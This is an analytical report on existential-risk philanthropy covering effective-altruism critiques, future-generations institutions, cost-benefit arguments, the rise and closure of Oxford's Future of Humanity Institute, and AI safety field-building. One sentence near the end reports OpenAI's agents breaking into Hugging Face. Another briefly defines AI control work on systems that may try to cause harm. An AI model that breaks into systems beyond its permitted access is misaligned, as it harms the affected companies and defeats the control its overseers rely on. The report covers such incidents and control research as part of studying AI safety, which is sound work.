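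Watney puts "wiser" before "capable", and the order matters because a defence ministry with excellent forecasters and quick procurement could deploy a dangerous AI system sooner than a slower ministry could. Greater competence lowers the risk only if officials are trying to lower it, or at least not raising it by accident. Competence is also easier to fund and measure, because a funder can count vacancies filled or months saved on a permit, while nobody has a comparable measure of wisdom.

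### The systemic-change objection

In a 2015 review of MacAskill's book in the *London Review of Books*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan objected that he takes the world as given in his calculations and assumes everyone else will carry on as before. Readers can then consider what one more donation would do without asking how the world became so unequal, or what people could change if they acted together. Political movements are hard to include in such calculations, and in her view effective altruists were more inclined to work with existing power than to understand it.

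Srinivasan was writing mainly about poverty, though her title, *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, made fun of the movement's interest in AI. Her point also applies to AI philanthropy. A donor who compares the safety teams at two AI companies has already accepted that private companies will build the technology.

Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours had answered the general charge a few months earlier, arguing that effective altruists were happy to work for systemic change when it looked like the best option. He could point to funding for criminal justice and immigration reform. The philosopher Jeff McMahan replied to Srinivasan that he was neither a community nor a state, so he could decide only what to do with his own resources, and that he had to take into account what other people were actually going to do.

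Brian Berkey gave the fullest reply to these critics in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2018). If they think that changing institutions would do more good than the charities effective altruists support, the dispute is about evidence, because effective altruists are already committed to agreeing if the evidence supports that claim. If they think that people should work to change institutions even where this would do less good, Berkey finds their position hard to defend, since it means leaving people worse off for the sake of a preferred method.

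Berkey successfully defends the principle, but people can still make bad estimates when they apply it. A grantmaker who wants to trace an effect back to a grant will find it easier to approve a training course than a decade of organising in which thousands of people share the credit. The original complaint also fits the movement less well than it did in 2015, because the movement's donors now pay for lobbying, housing reform and election advertising. The question now is what kind of politics they are willing to support, and Bliss's study has the best evidence.

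### How the movement's lawyers choose

Bliss, who teaches law at the University of Denver, spent five months in 2021 and 2022 observing the Legal Priorities Project, which students and a visiting professor had founded at Harvard Law School in 2020. He sat in on 59 online meetings and read internal documents. Over three years he also interviewed 53 people, who between them worked full-time for 18 organisations, and went to more than 20 conferences and workshops. He coded his notes for recurring themes and built his account from those, rather than setting out to test a hypothesis.

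Bliss found that these lawyers first looked for the cause in which they could do the most good and then worked backwards, whereas lawyers who work for social causes usually start with a cause or with a community that asks for help. One internal plan started from a world that safeguards "humanity's long-term potential", a goal the plan itself described as far too vague to guide decisions. It then worked back to policymakers who value research on existential risk, to relationships with those policymakers, and finally to the contacts the organisation should make now. Before commenting on a draft United Nations declaration, the staff debated at length whether their comments would change anything and what else they could do with the time. This is unusually systematic. Bliss cites an earlier survey in which only 14% of American public interest law organisations had an extensive formal process for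 such decisions.

The same lawyers were wary of a mass movement. Scholars of law and social change tend to recommend building popular support, because it makes court victories last and keeps lawyers answerable to the people they represent. Many of Bliss's subjects feared that a broad campaign would politicise existential risk and weaken their own standards of reasoning. They valued doubt and dissent and distrusted strong emotion, and Bliss describes these attitudes as almost exactly the opposite of what helps a movement recruit. Some changed how they spoke to outsiders. One said that policymakers dislike the way effective altruists talk about uncertainty, so "you need to speak a different dialect with them".

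Srinivasan could fairly take some of this as support. The lawyers were trying to change institutions, but mostly by giving expert advice to people who already had power. But some worried that answering only to future people, who can never complain, would mean answering to nobody. Others kept in mind that $5,000 spent on an event might have saved a child's life instead.

By the end of the study, Bliss had joined the organisation's strategy discussions. He broadly agrees that existential risk matters, and he invited participants to comment on a draft. He discloses this and notes that his good relations with the group probably influenced his interpretations. The central organisation was small, with about a dozen people at its general meetings. The study is good evidence of how these lawyers reasoned among colleagues, but it does not measure whether their method chose better projects than an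 ordinary one would have.

### Giving future people a voice

If governments neglect future people because they have no vote, one remedy could be to give them representatives. *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, a chapter by Tyler John and William MacAskill in *The Long View*, proposes four reforms. As Cargill and John summarise them, governments would create research institutions and archivists to study and record matters of long-term importance. They would also assess how policies affect posterity, add a legislative chamber for future generations, and convene "futures assemblies", panels of citizens with an explicit mandate to represent people not yet born.

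The proposals differ most in how much power they would transfer. A research office can only inform ministers, who can ignore it. An impact assessment forces them to consider a policy's long-term effects, but they may still go ahead with it. A chamber of parliament could amend or delay laws, depending on its constitution. That would make it the most useful of the four and the hardest to obtain, since politicians would have to give up some of their power.

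Every seat would still belong to a living person who has to guess what future people would want. The lawyers in Bliss's study answered that future people will presumably want to survive and have their basic needs met, and that they will want to make their own choices, so the present generation should avoid anything irreversible. These answers strongly support preventing extinction, but they are little help with public debt or nuclear power, where each side already claims to represent future generations.

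Weaker bodies already exist. The UK's All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations was an informal group of members of both houses, with no power to legislate or to compel ministers to answer. It could hold meetings, publish reports and ask its members to raise an issue. Cargill and John report that, with the equivalent of one full-time employee for one year, it attracted 75 parliamentarians, supported Lord Bird's Well-being of Future Generations Bill, started an inquiry into longtermism in policymaking and pushed Parliament to set up a committee on risk assessment.

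The evidence for that success comes from its supporters. One of the group's coordinators wrote the chapter about it, and the book's editors worked for a philanthropic adviser that wanted donors to fund such work. Lord Bird's bill never became law. The House of Lords did appoint the committee, which published a report on extreme risks in 2021, but the appointment came in the first year of COVID-19, when many people wanted Parliament to examine how the country prepares for disasters. The group may well have helped, and because it cost only one salary, even a modest contribution would have been very good value.

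Wales has gone further. A 2015 law requires its public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and created a Future Generations Commissioner. The commissioner can advise these bodies, review how they reach decisions and make recommendations, which they must follow unless they have good reason not to. The commissioner cannot overturn a decision. The best-known case is a planned motorway around Newport, which the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed and the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The First Minister cited the cost and the environmental damage, and environmental groups had fought the road for years. Howe's objection probably made the road easier to cancel, but it might have been cancelled anyway.

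The UN Declaration on Future Generations, which member states adopted in September 2024, has the widest reach but the least force. Governments promise in it to take future generations into account, but it is not binding and creates no court or budget. Before the summit, Bliss wrote that observers expected the declaration to produce a special envoy and a duty to report on global catastrophic risks. Governments only noted the proposal for an envoy, and they agreed to review progress at a General Assembly meeting during the session that begins in 2028. One of Bliss's interviewees thought such texts could still shape "the common language that people use". That may be true, but any effect would be very hard to detect after two years.

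Courts can sometimes turn a vague promise into an obligation. Researchers in the movement have counted 81 national constitutions that mention future generations. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled against a national climate law because it left too much of the burden of cutting emissions to later years. Climate cases have an advantage over AI cases, however, because young people can cite measured emissions and an official target in court. Bliss's lawyers hoped judges would extend rights across time, but they did not assume anyone would enforce those rights.

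### The case for ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley think democracies can justify far more spending to prevent catastrophes without giving any weight to future people. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their risk estimates for the next hundred years, most of them taken from the philosopher Toby Ord, are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car crash.

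Shulman and Thornley then put together a programme of precautions, including vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research, and assess it with the method that US agencies use for road safety and pollution. Agencies estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, and use that to calculate the value of one "statistical life". They use the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range and a high discount rate, which gives less weight to benefits that arrive later.

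| Step in Shulman and Thornley's calculation | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cost of the programme over ten years | under $400 billion |
| Fall in the chance of a global catastrophe this decade | 0.1 percentage points |
| Fall in each American's risk of death (multiply by 5/9) | 0.055 percentage points |
| American lives saved on average (multiply by 330 million) | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
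| Value today, discounted at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Part of that value for Americans alive now (80%) | $517 billion |

The fraction 5/9 comes from 5 billion deaths in a world of at most 9 billion people. The programme passes the cost-benefit test even if the government ignores foreigners and everyone born later. Under less cautious assumptions, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. These assumptions are a value of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a fall in risk of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate.

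The fall of 0.1 percentage points has neither a published source nor a stated margin for error, unlike nearly all the other figures in the table. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit the available evidence, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the number easier to picture but only restates the claim. They acknowledge that a full defence would need more space than they have.

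On their cautious assumptions, the programme must lower the risk by 0.062 percentage points to break even ($400 billion divided by $646 billion, times 0.1). Whether that is plausible depends on how much risk there is to remove.

| Chance of a global catastrophe this century | Chance this decade | Share of the risk the programme must remove to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (Shulman and Thornley) | 1.85% | 3% |
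| 5% | 0.51% | 12% |
| 1% | 0.10% | 62% |

Someone who accepts Ord's estimates needs to believe only that $400 billion would prevent about one catastrophe in 30, a seemingly modest claim, but someone who puts the century's risk at 1% would have to believe it could prevent most of them. With the higher value of life and the lower discount rate, the three shares fall to about 1%, 5% and 25%. The argument is therefore fairly robust for people who already think the danger is serious, but much less so for the sceptics it is meant to persuade. Shulman and Thornley's preferred figure of 0.5 points is also more ambitious than it looks, since it would mean removing more than a quarter of the danger from all three sources in ten years.

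The parts of the total also differ widely. About $300 billion of the $320 billion in itemised costs is for pandemics, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The AI spending would pay for itself if it had a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. To pay for themselves, the pandemic measures would have to remove roughly 15% of the engineered-pandemic risk, if that risk were Ord's 3%. His figure counts only existential catastrophes, so the total risk would be higher and the required share lower.

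For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley have a second argument, which uses the historical risk instead of an estimate for an unprecedented disaster. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the annual risk from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures would cost. They call this reduction of one fifth easily achievable, again without much evidence.

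A break-even figure also depends on the assumption that none of the measures backfires. Shulman and Thornley note that experts disagree about the likely effects of the nuclear proposals. Some people in the movement believe that money meant for AI safety has already accelerated AI.

### Why they would not ask for more

A government that gave overwhelming moral weight to the loss of all future generations would spend far more on preventing extinction than ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. It might raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and build underground colonies whose residents never left. Shulman and Thornley argue that voters would reject such policies, and that longtermists should not want them anyway, because the best measures against extinction already pass a cost-benefit test.

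They also expect each additional measure to reduce risk by less than the one before. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the first number lowers the total risk by half a percentage point. If early detection has already halved the second number, the same research lowers it by only a quarter of a point. The claim that an ordinary policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one depends on real measures reducing each other's effect in this way. Their evidence that AI risk is neglected is also out of date. They put worldwide spending on catastrophic AI risk below $100 million a year, but Coefficient Giving alone committed more than three times as much in 2025.

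Shulman and Thornley leave some room for longtermism. Refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation would save hardly anyone alive today, so they fail the ordinary cost-benefit test. But citizens may be willing to pay for them out of moral conviction, and an average of $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. Longtermists can try to increase that willingness through open persuasion. In one survey, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. People who agree with that judgement may still be unwilling to pay a tax to prevent extinction.

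Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to keep to this limit in private as well as in public, and even after governments have funded everything that passes. Otherwise, people may reasonably fear that longtermists would impose heavy burdens on them if given the chance, and may shut longtermists out of politics. Such a commitment would meet part of the democratic objection to the movement's donors, but it would be difficult to enforce across a loose network of people who disagree about much else.

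The proposal also faces the problem Shulman and Thornley began with. US agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations since the Reagan administration, but most of this programme is spending, which Congress can refuse to fund however favourable the benefit-cost ratio. A calculation gives officials who are already willing to act something to show colleagues, but it doesn't give unwilling officials a reason to care.

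### Where the money went

The largest visible sums from existential-risk donors have gone to work other than changing governments, which suggests that political neglect may not be their main concern. The yearly totals that Coefficient Giving reports for AI cover research, security and training, and its largest AI safety grant went to a new research organisation, Resolution. These donors seem to compare projects at the margin and build an organisation when they find a gap.

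The comparison is less damning than it looks, because foundation totals leave out donors' own political gifts. Influence can also cost less than research, so a donor could sincerely believe that governments matter most and still spend more on research. The parliamentary group in London needed one salary, while a laboratory needs hundreds of researchers and a great deal of computing power.

The case for representing future generations is less visible in the movement's funding. The book that Longview Philanthropy's staff edited in 2021 had four chapters on long-term policymaking, alongside essays on pandemics, climate insurance and AI. Longview now has a pooled fund for frontier AI, and the rules that Jaan Tallinn lists among his priorities also concern AI. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years have little reason to spend that time designing a new chamber of parliament.

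Watney's appointment could shift some money towards government itself, but it is too recent to judge.

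## Why did funders found university centres, and why do they now found independent institutes?

Eliezer Yudkowsky started his institute outside the universities in 2000, but many later donors wanted the work they funded to carry a university's name. Between 2005 and 2016 they helped to pay for centres at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley. The largest AI safety grants that Coefficient Giving has described in 2026 went instead to organisations that no university controls. One advantage of independence is easier hiring, since a well-funded institute at Oxford could barely hire in its last years. Funders' newer reasons have more to do with the cost of AI researchers and how little time may be left.

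### What a university gives and what it costs

A new subject has no journals, degrees or senior professors of its own, so outsiders struggle to tell serious work from speculation. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), his history of the Oxford institute where he worked, Sandberg explains that academic funders prefer research that already has prestige, a track record and an obvious home discipline. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had none of these when it opened, but it had Oxford's name, which probably helped with officials too. The UK Parliament invited at least eight of FHI's researchers to present their work, and others in government sought the institute's advice on extreme risks.

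Universities also have students and can award degrees. From 2018 FHI paid for doctoral scholarships, which attracted people from law, engineering, computer science, medicine and zoology. Some of them might not have considered an institute that could not award a doctorate.

In return, FHI had to follow Oxford's rules. Outside faculty members sat on its appointment panels, and new staff had to fit the university's pay scales. Pablo's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the lessons Sandberg drew. He found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines other than philosophy, although the institute existed to mix disciplines. Oxford also made it very hard to dismiss anyone, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30% of them. The philosopher Richard Chappell objected in the comments that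 such contracts put off established academics, especially those with families, who would have to give up a permanent job.

Oxford's administration was slow. After a funder and the university had both approved one small grant, an administrator had to read and write 308 emails before FHI could spend it.

FHI was also under pressure to publish. It had only three salaried researchers besides its director in its first years, yet it produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. Some of this work served mainly to satisfy a grant or to look respectable to other academics. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told the journalist Tom Ough that the philosophy faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* is the fullest independent account of the institute.

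Not all of this pressure came from the university. According to an early defence of FHI, its output was scattered because a shortage of unrestricted money forced staff to chase academic grants. A donor eventually solved that problem while the institute remained at Oxford.

### What FHI did with the money

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, according to its closing statement and to Sandberg and Ough, though Campos and Schiff give the date as 2003. In 2005, James Martin, who had made his money in information technology, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for FHI, which began as a three-year project. In its founding notice, FHI said it would look for points where a moderate investment could have enormous effects. The prospect of such leverage later drew larger donors to the field.

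Sandberg lists the main sums that kept the project going for 19 years.

| Source of money | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin's school at Oxford | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| The same school, for work on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute, to FHI researchers | 2015 | $1.8 million |
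| European Research Council | mid-2010s | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

These sums come to roughly £22 million, about two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy. Being part of a university had therefore not freed FHI from dependence on one funder. The early money also came with more conditions. Amlin wanted research on whether insurers who all relied on the same catastrophe models might fail together. The question was useful, but Bostrom's staff would not have put it first.

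FHI first concentrated on the ethics of human enhancement. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. Its success brought in much larger grants. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) then introduced existential risk to a general audience, and Boris Johnson quoted Ord at the United Nations. Sandberg says FHI regularly took up a neglected subject, showed that progress was possible, and moved on once others had joined. He admits that his account is somewhat biased and that other groups were also early in many of these subjects.

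FHI reached about 40 staff just before the pandemic. By June 2022 it was back to the size it had been in 2017.

### Why Oxford closed it

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from raising money or hiring. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

In its closing statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Oxford told Ough that it had decided to close the institute after one of its regular reviews of how best to organise its research, and that it recognised the institute's contribution. *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, an article in the student newspaper Cherwell, reports that a spokesperson called the decision "difficult" and thanked the research team. Oxford gave no reason in either statement. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated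 reason was a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

FHI had enough money but could not spend much of its 2018 grant, the largest donation the faculty had ever received, because the faculty had little capacity to process appointments and then froze them. One commenter on Pablo's post estimated that at least £10 million was still in the bank in 2020. FHI could have survived a ban on fundraising for years, but an institute whose staff are on short contracts shrinks quickly if it cannot replace the people who leave.

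FHI and the faculty each had grievances. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, had led a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19, and a philanthropist offered to pay to expand it to the whole world. The expansion never happened because the university's procedures made the grant too hard to accept, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers. The faculty objected to staff who used Gmail, travelled without risk assessments and once left it paying for a guest's forgotten SIM card. These complaints were minor, but FHI had become larger than the faculty that had to administer it, and most of its staff were not philosophers.

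Former staff disagree about who was more to blame. Carrick Flynn, the administrator who dealt with the 308 emails, wrote under Pablo's post that "FHI died because Oxford killed it". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had dealt with the faculty for four years, commented that Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship was probably the biggest single cause. He had left well before the freeze, so he is a better witness to how relations soured than to how they ended. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, made a similar complaint in his resignation letter of August 2021. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there, and Bostrom thought it set the institute back about a year. Sandberg also concedes that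 FHI "did not invest enough in university politics".

A scandal over a racist email, which some outsiders have suggested as the explanation, cannot account for the freeze. Bostrom wrote the email in 1996 and apologised for it in January 2023, more than two years after the freeze began. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. He says the university also told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure. But the suspension came at a bad time. Bostrom was not allowed to contact his colleagues, and the university would not discuss FHI's future with them because that was a matter for the director.

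Senior staff trying to save the institute considered appointing a chief executive, joining an Oxford college, moving to the physics department or leaving the university. They were reluctant to leave because they valued the connection with Oxford. FHI had also asked Open Philanthropy, the donor behind the faculty's largest gift, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. Open Philanthropy could not get the university to change its rules.

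Ough's account relies heavily on former FHI staff because the university would not answer his detailed questions and the faculty's chair declined to comment. The faculty may have had better reasons than anyone has made public. The Global Priorities Institute, another young institute with similar interests, outlasted FHI in the same faculty. Its work was closer to ordinary academic philosophy, so a university could evidently house some of this research more easily than the rest.

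### Cambridge, Berkeley and the group that left

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) opened at Cambridge in 2012. Jaan Tallinn, who provided the first money, founded it with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. Ó hÉigeartaigh, then FHI's administrator, became its first executive director. CSER's *Support us*, a fundraising page, lists more than 30 workshops and an influence on the Pope's encyclical on climate change among the centre's achievements. Although Cambridge hosts the centre, CSER tells potential donors that none of its work would be possible without them.

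CSER also helped to establish the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which began work in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust. The trust is an old British charity that funds research in many disciplines and does not focus on existential risk. The grant went to a Cambridge-led group of universities that included Oxford, and a private institute would have found such a grant much harder to win. In 2023 Cambridge brought both centres into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity.

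At Berkeley, the computer scientist Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016 with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Its researchers study how a machine could learn what people want instead of pursuing a fixed, badly specified goal. Russell was already a professor and the co-author of a standard AI textbook. Researchers in his department routinely published papers on machine learning, so his centre's work needed much less justification than that of a group of futurists in a philosophy faculty.

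The Centre for the Governance of AI is the closest thing to a test of whether leaving a university helps. Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set it up as a programme on AI governance, the study and making of rules, standards and institutions for AI. It published a research agenda for the subject in 2018 and became FHI's largest team. It left Oxford in 2021. Sandberg reports that it did so to escape the faculty's restrictions and that it has done very well since. FHI stayed at Oxford and closed in 2024. Independence clearly helped, but demand may also explain some of the difference, because governments and companies were starting to want advice on AI policy and there was no such market for much of FHI's work.

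Donors still support universities and have funded think tanks inside them, most notably Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Universities are still the best place to train doctoral students and persuade sceptical professors that a subject is respectable. But AI safety needs that kind of help less than it did in 2005, when few people with other career options would have worked on it.

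### The institutes of 2026

Resolution, originally called Sequent, shows how different the new organisations are. Its researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. They want stronger grounds for confidence than current methods give, and they hope to combine theory with automated research, in which AI systems do much of the work. They argue that this requires a large organisation with a lot of computing power. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Resolution was established in June and that the grant was announced in July. The $160 million commitment is about five times the total funding in the FHI table.

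*Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the founders' introduction to the organisation, describes a team drawn mostly from two existing groups. Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, was chief scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and several colleagues came with him. Others came from Timaeus, a non-profit whose head of research, Daniel Murfet, had already given up a tenured university post to work on alignment. Resolution told readers of Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* that after a couple of months it had merged with Timaeus, found offices and grown to nearly 30 staff, whereas FHI took more than a decade to reach 40.

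The comparison makes Resolution look better than it should, because a merger adds people to an institute quickly without adding them to the field. To judge the grant, a funder would have to estimate how much more these researchers can do together, with far more computing power, than they were doing before. Their move also deprived the government institute of some of the people who had run its £30 million programme of alignment research grants.

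Coefficient Giving also quickly approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute, a first grant to the Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman. Its renewed grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is more than double the funder's support over the previous four years and will let Epoch roughly triple its capacity. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for its work on AI control, or ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Stan gives Redwood's grant as $36 million, which may cover only one year.

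Most of the funder's grants over $20 million for catastrophic risks date from this year. Its staff think AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years and that grantees need time to hire and plan, so they consider a dollar now worth more than a dollar in two years. They also encourage grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and for salaries high enough to compete for the best people. Oxford's pay scales would have ruled out such salaries, and its hiring process would have wasted much of the time available.

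### How a funder starts an organisation

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched in 2026, turns its grantmakers' search for founders into a public call for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations. The funder's staff think AI needs institutions like aviation's certification authorities and accident investigators, or finance's auditors and deposit insurance, and that a shortage of founders is delaying them. They have therefore hired talent scouts, offered a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder, and planned workshops and pitch days. They are especially interested in staff at the leading AI companies, many of whom they believe could do more good by starting their own organisations.

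Alexander Berger points to a precedent from another field, the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank that the businessman Ed Scott helped to start. According to his letter for Coefficient Giving, new organisations take far more staff time per dollar at first, but the effort can be worthwhile because they can later absorb much larger grants. A grantmaker who spends months helping one founder may have to neglect a dozen existing grantees. Berger let his teams make different choices, and some are expanding the groups they already fund while others are starting new ones.

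The approach relies on grantmakers knowing what is missing. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues for keeping more money available for ideas that no funder has had, though the fund's managers accept that a funder can usefully decide what should exist and then find someone to build it. They also think the number of founders depends on how costly it is to try, and that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens. James Martin's support for FHI was closer to this open-ended funding. He paid for a small group with a vague brief, and no grantmaker in 2005 would have specified a book on superintelligence as the expected result.

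Some researchers still design and start their own institutes. Cryptographers and others founded RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, to develop precise definitions of safety and mechanisms that meet them. They organise it themselves and emphasise that it differs from groups that look for faults in finished AI systems.

### Speed and outside checks

Some of Oxford's procedures protected nobody. Flynn sent the first of his 308 emails after the people responsible for judging the grant had approved it. But university research also faced useful checks from outsiders. A professor with no ties to the movement could sit on an appointment panel and question whether a candidate was any good, and a journal's referee could reject a weak argument. An independent institute can keep such safeguards, for example by submitting papers to journals or appointing a sceptic to its board, but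 no university will require it to.

It is unclear how much these checks achieved at FHI. Bostrom deliberately shielded his staff from ordinary academic demands, and they became freer to ignore journals as their funding improved. In personal reflections after the closure, Sandberg wrote that the group's shared picture of the world and the future may have needed "more constant challenge". He hoped for more institutes that did not all think alike. Critics cited by Campos and Schiff call AI safety a "near-monoculture", and the founders of a new institute can easily reproduce one by hiring people they already know.

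When a university no longer reviews the work, more depends on the funder, and at Coefficient Giving two people can approve a typical grant. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a tiny number of advisers vet opportunities for dozens of philanthropists. An adviser who has also recruited the founder will want the project to succeed, which makes it harder to recommend closing it two years later. The advisers can move quickly partly because so few people have to agree, so adding reviewers would slow them down. Avoiding that delay may justify having fewer reviewers for a $10 million first grant, but a few weeks of review by hostile referees would be a minor drawback when the grant is $160 million.

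Generous philanthropic funding reduces an investigator's need for money from AI companies, but the funder may have a stake in one of them. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Redwood's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, and the stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, according to Forbes India. He and Cari Tuna had moved it to a non-profit vehicle earlier that year, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, and they own no part of OpenAI. None of this shows that the investigation was biased, but readers should know about the funder's financial tie to a rival of OpenAI.

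Future donors may have even closer ties to AI companies, because much of the expected new money depends on those companies' stock-market listings. A fall in their share prices could then reduce many safety budgets at once. Organisations that have hired on the assumption of continued growth are most at risk. Resolution already plans to raise about ten times as much again, and *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* warns that its researchers will need more people or computing power later.

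A university would offer only partial protection if the money stopped. Russell would keep his professorship, but researchers on short contracts, like most of those at FHI, would still lose their jobs. Having several funders is a better safeguard, and an independent institute can arrange that itself. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI, another AI safety research organisation, raised more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 from supporters that included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Their combined commitments were about a fifth of what Resolution received from one funder.

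## How is a research field built from a handful of people?

When Open Philanthropy started to fund AI safety in 2015, there were very few researchers for institutes to hire. Donors have since paid for courses, fellowships and small grants that can take a student with no background in the subject to a full-time job in it. The field has grown to something over 1,000 people, though it is less clear how much of that growth the training caused. Critics think that this close-knit community has passed its blind spots on to its recruits.

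### One route into the field

Suppose Nadia, a computer science student, joins a campus group on AI safety. Anyone can come, and volunteers run it, so it needs little more than their time and some books. She reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who studies the field, named both as part of its canon in a podcast interview, Overthink's *Episode 101*. Nadia also follows arguments on web forums and takes an introductory online course, like the one the training organisation BlueDot offers. She can do all of this before anyone has to decide whether she has any talent for research.

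Selection matters more in the programmes that follow. ARENA is a short, intensive course in the engineering skills that safety research requires. If Nadia does well there, she can apply to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late-2025 article in Transformer, reports that a close-knit group of donors with ties to effective altruism pays for much of this training, including ARENA and MATS. Mentored research costs far more per person than a reading group, and Coefficient Giving reports that MATS now has a few dozen full-time staff.

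After MATS, Nadia may need a grant to finish her project or support herself while she looks for work. The average grant from EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund was about $42,000. The fund's managers decide who gets a grant, and a mentor's opinion probably matters a lot. Then a non-profit, a government institute or an AI company may hire her. Donors will usually keep paying her salary if she joins a non-profit, but companies can pay much more. Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger writes that some of the people he wants to recruit as grantmakers could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at a large AI company.

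Few careers go so smoothly. In a forum discussion guneyulasturker started about building a similar field for AI welfare, one participant described applying for money to found an organisation. They instead received a career-transition grant through Longview and joined another group as an early employee, which they thought was for the best.

Other people get stuck after the first course. A field-builder who talked to some BlueDot graduates two or three years ago found that they had expected a series of courses to turn them into researchers. They struggled to get into MATS or similar programs, and a few lost interest in the field. These are anecdotes, but the admissions figures make them easy to believe. MATS takes around 100 people at a time and admits 4–7% of applicants, so roughly 1,400 to 2,500 people apply for each cohort. People who advertise introductory courses ought to mention the admission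 rate.

### What MATS's success rate can show

MATS has grown from the $250,000 student project of 2019 to several cohorts a year. Transformer reports that applications have risen roughly twentyfold in three years. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by someone who helped to build MATS, gives a growth rate of 1.8 times a year, or less than sixfold over three years. The figures may cover different periods or count applications differently.

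MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger repeats the figure in Coefficient Giving's annual letter, where he also discloses that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. The placement rate is impressive, but it doesn't measure the programme's effect, because some alumni might have entered the field anyway. Suppose 100 people finish a programme and 80 of them take jobs in the field. If 50 of those 80 would have done so without the programme, it added 30 people.

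Strict selection makes this problem worse. Someone who beats 19 other applicants for a place is likely to be able and determined, and probably had other ways into the field. If this hypothetical programme cost $5 million, it would have spent $62,500 per placement, but about $167,000 per additional researcher.

Even the figure of 30 could be too high. If employers had only 80 vacancies and would have filled them regardless, the graduates displaced other candidates, and the field gained only whatever extra skill the graduates brought. The figure could also understate the benefit, because the 50 who would have entered anyway may have arrived a year earlier or learned to do better research.

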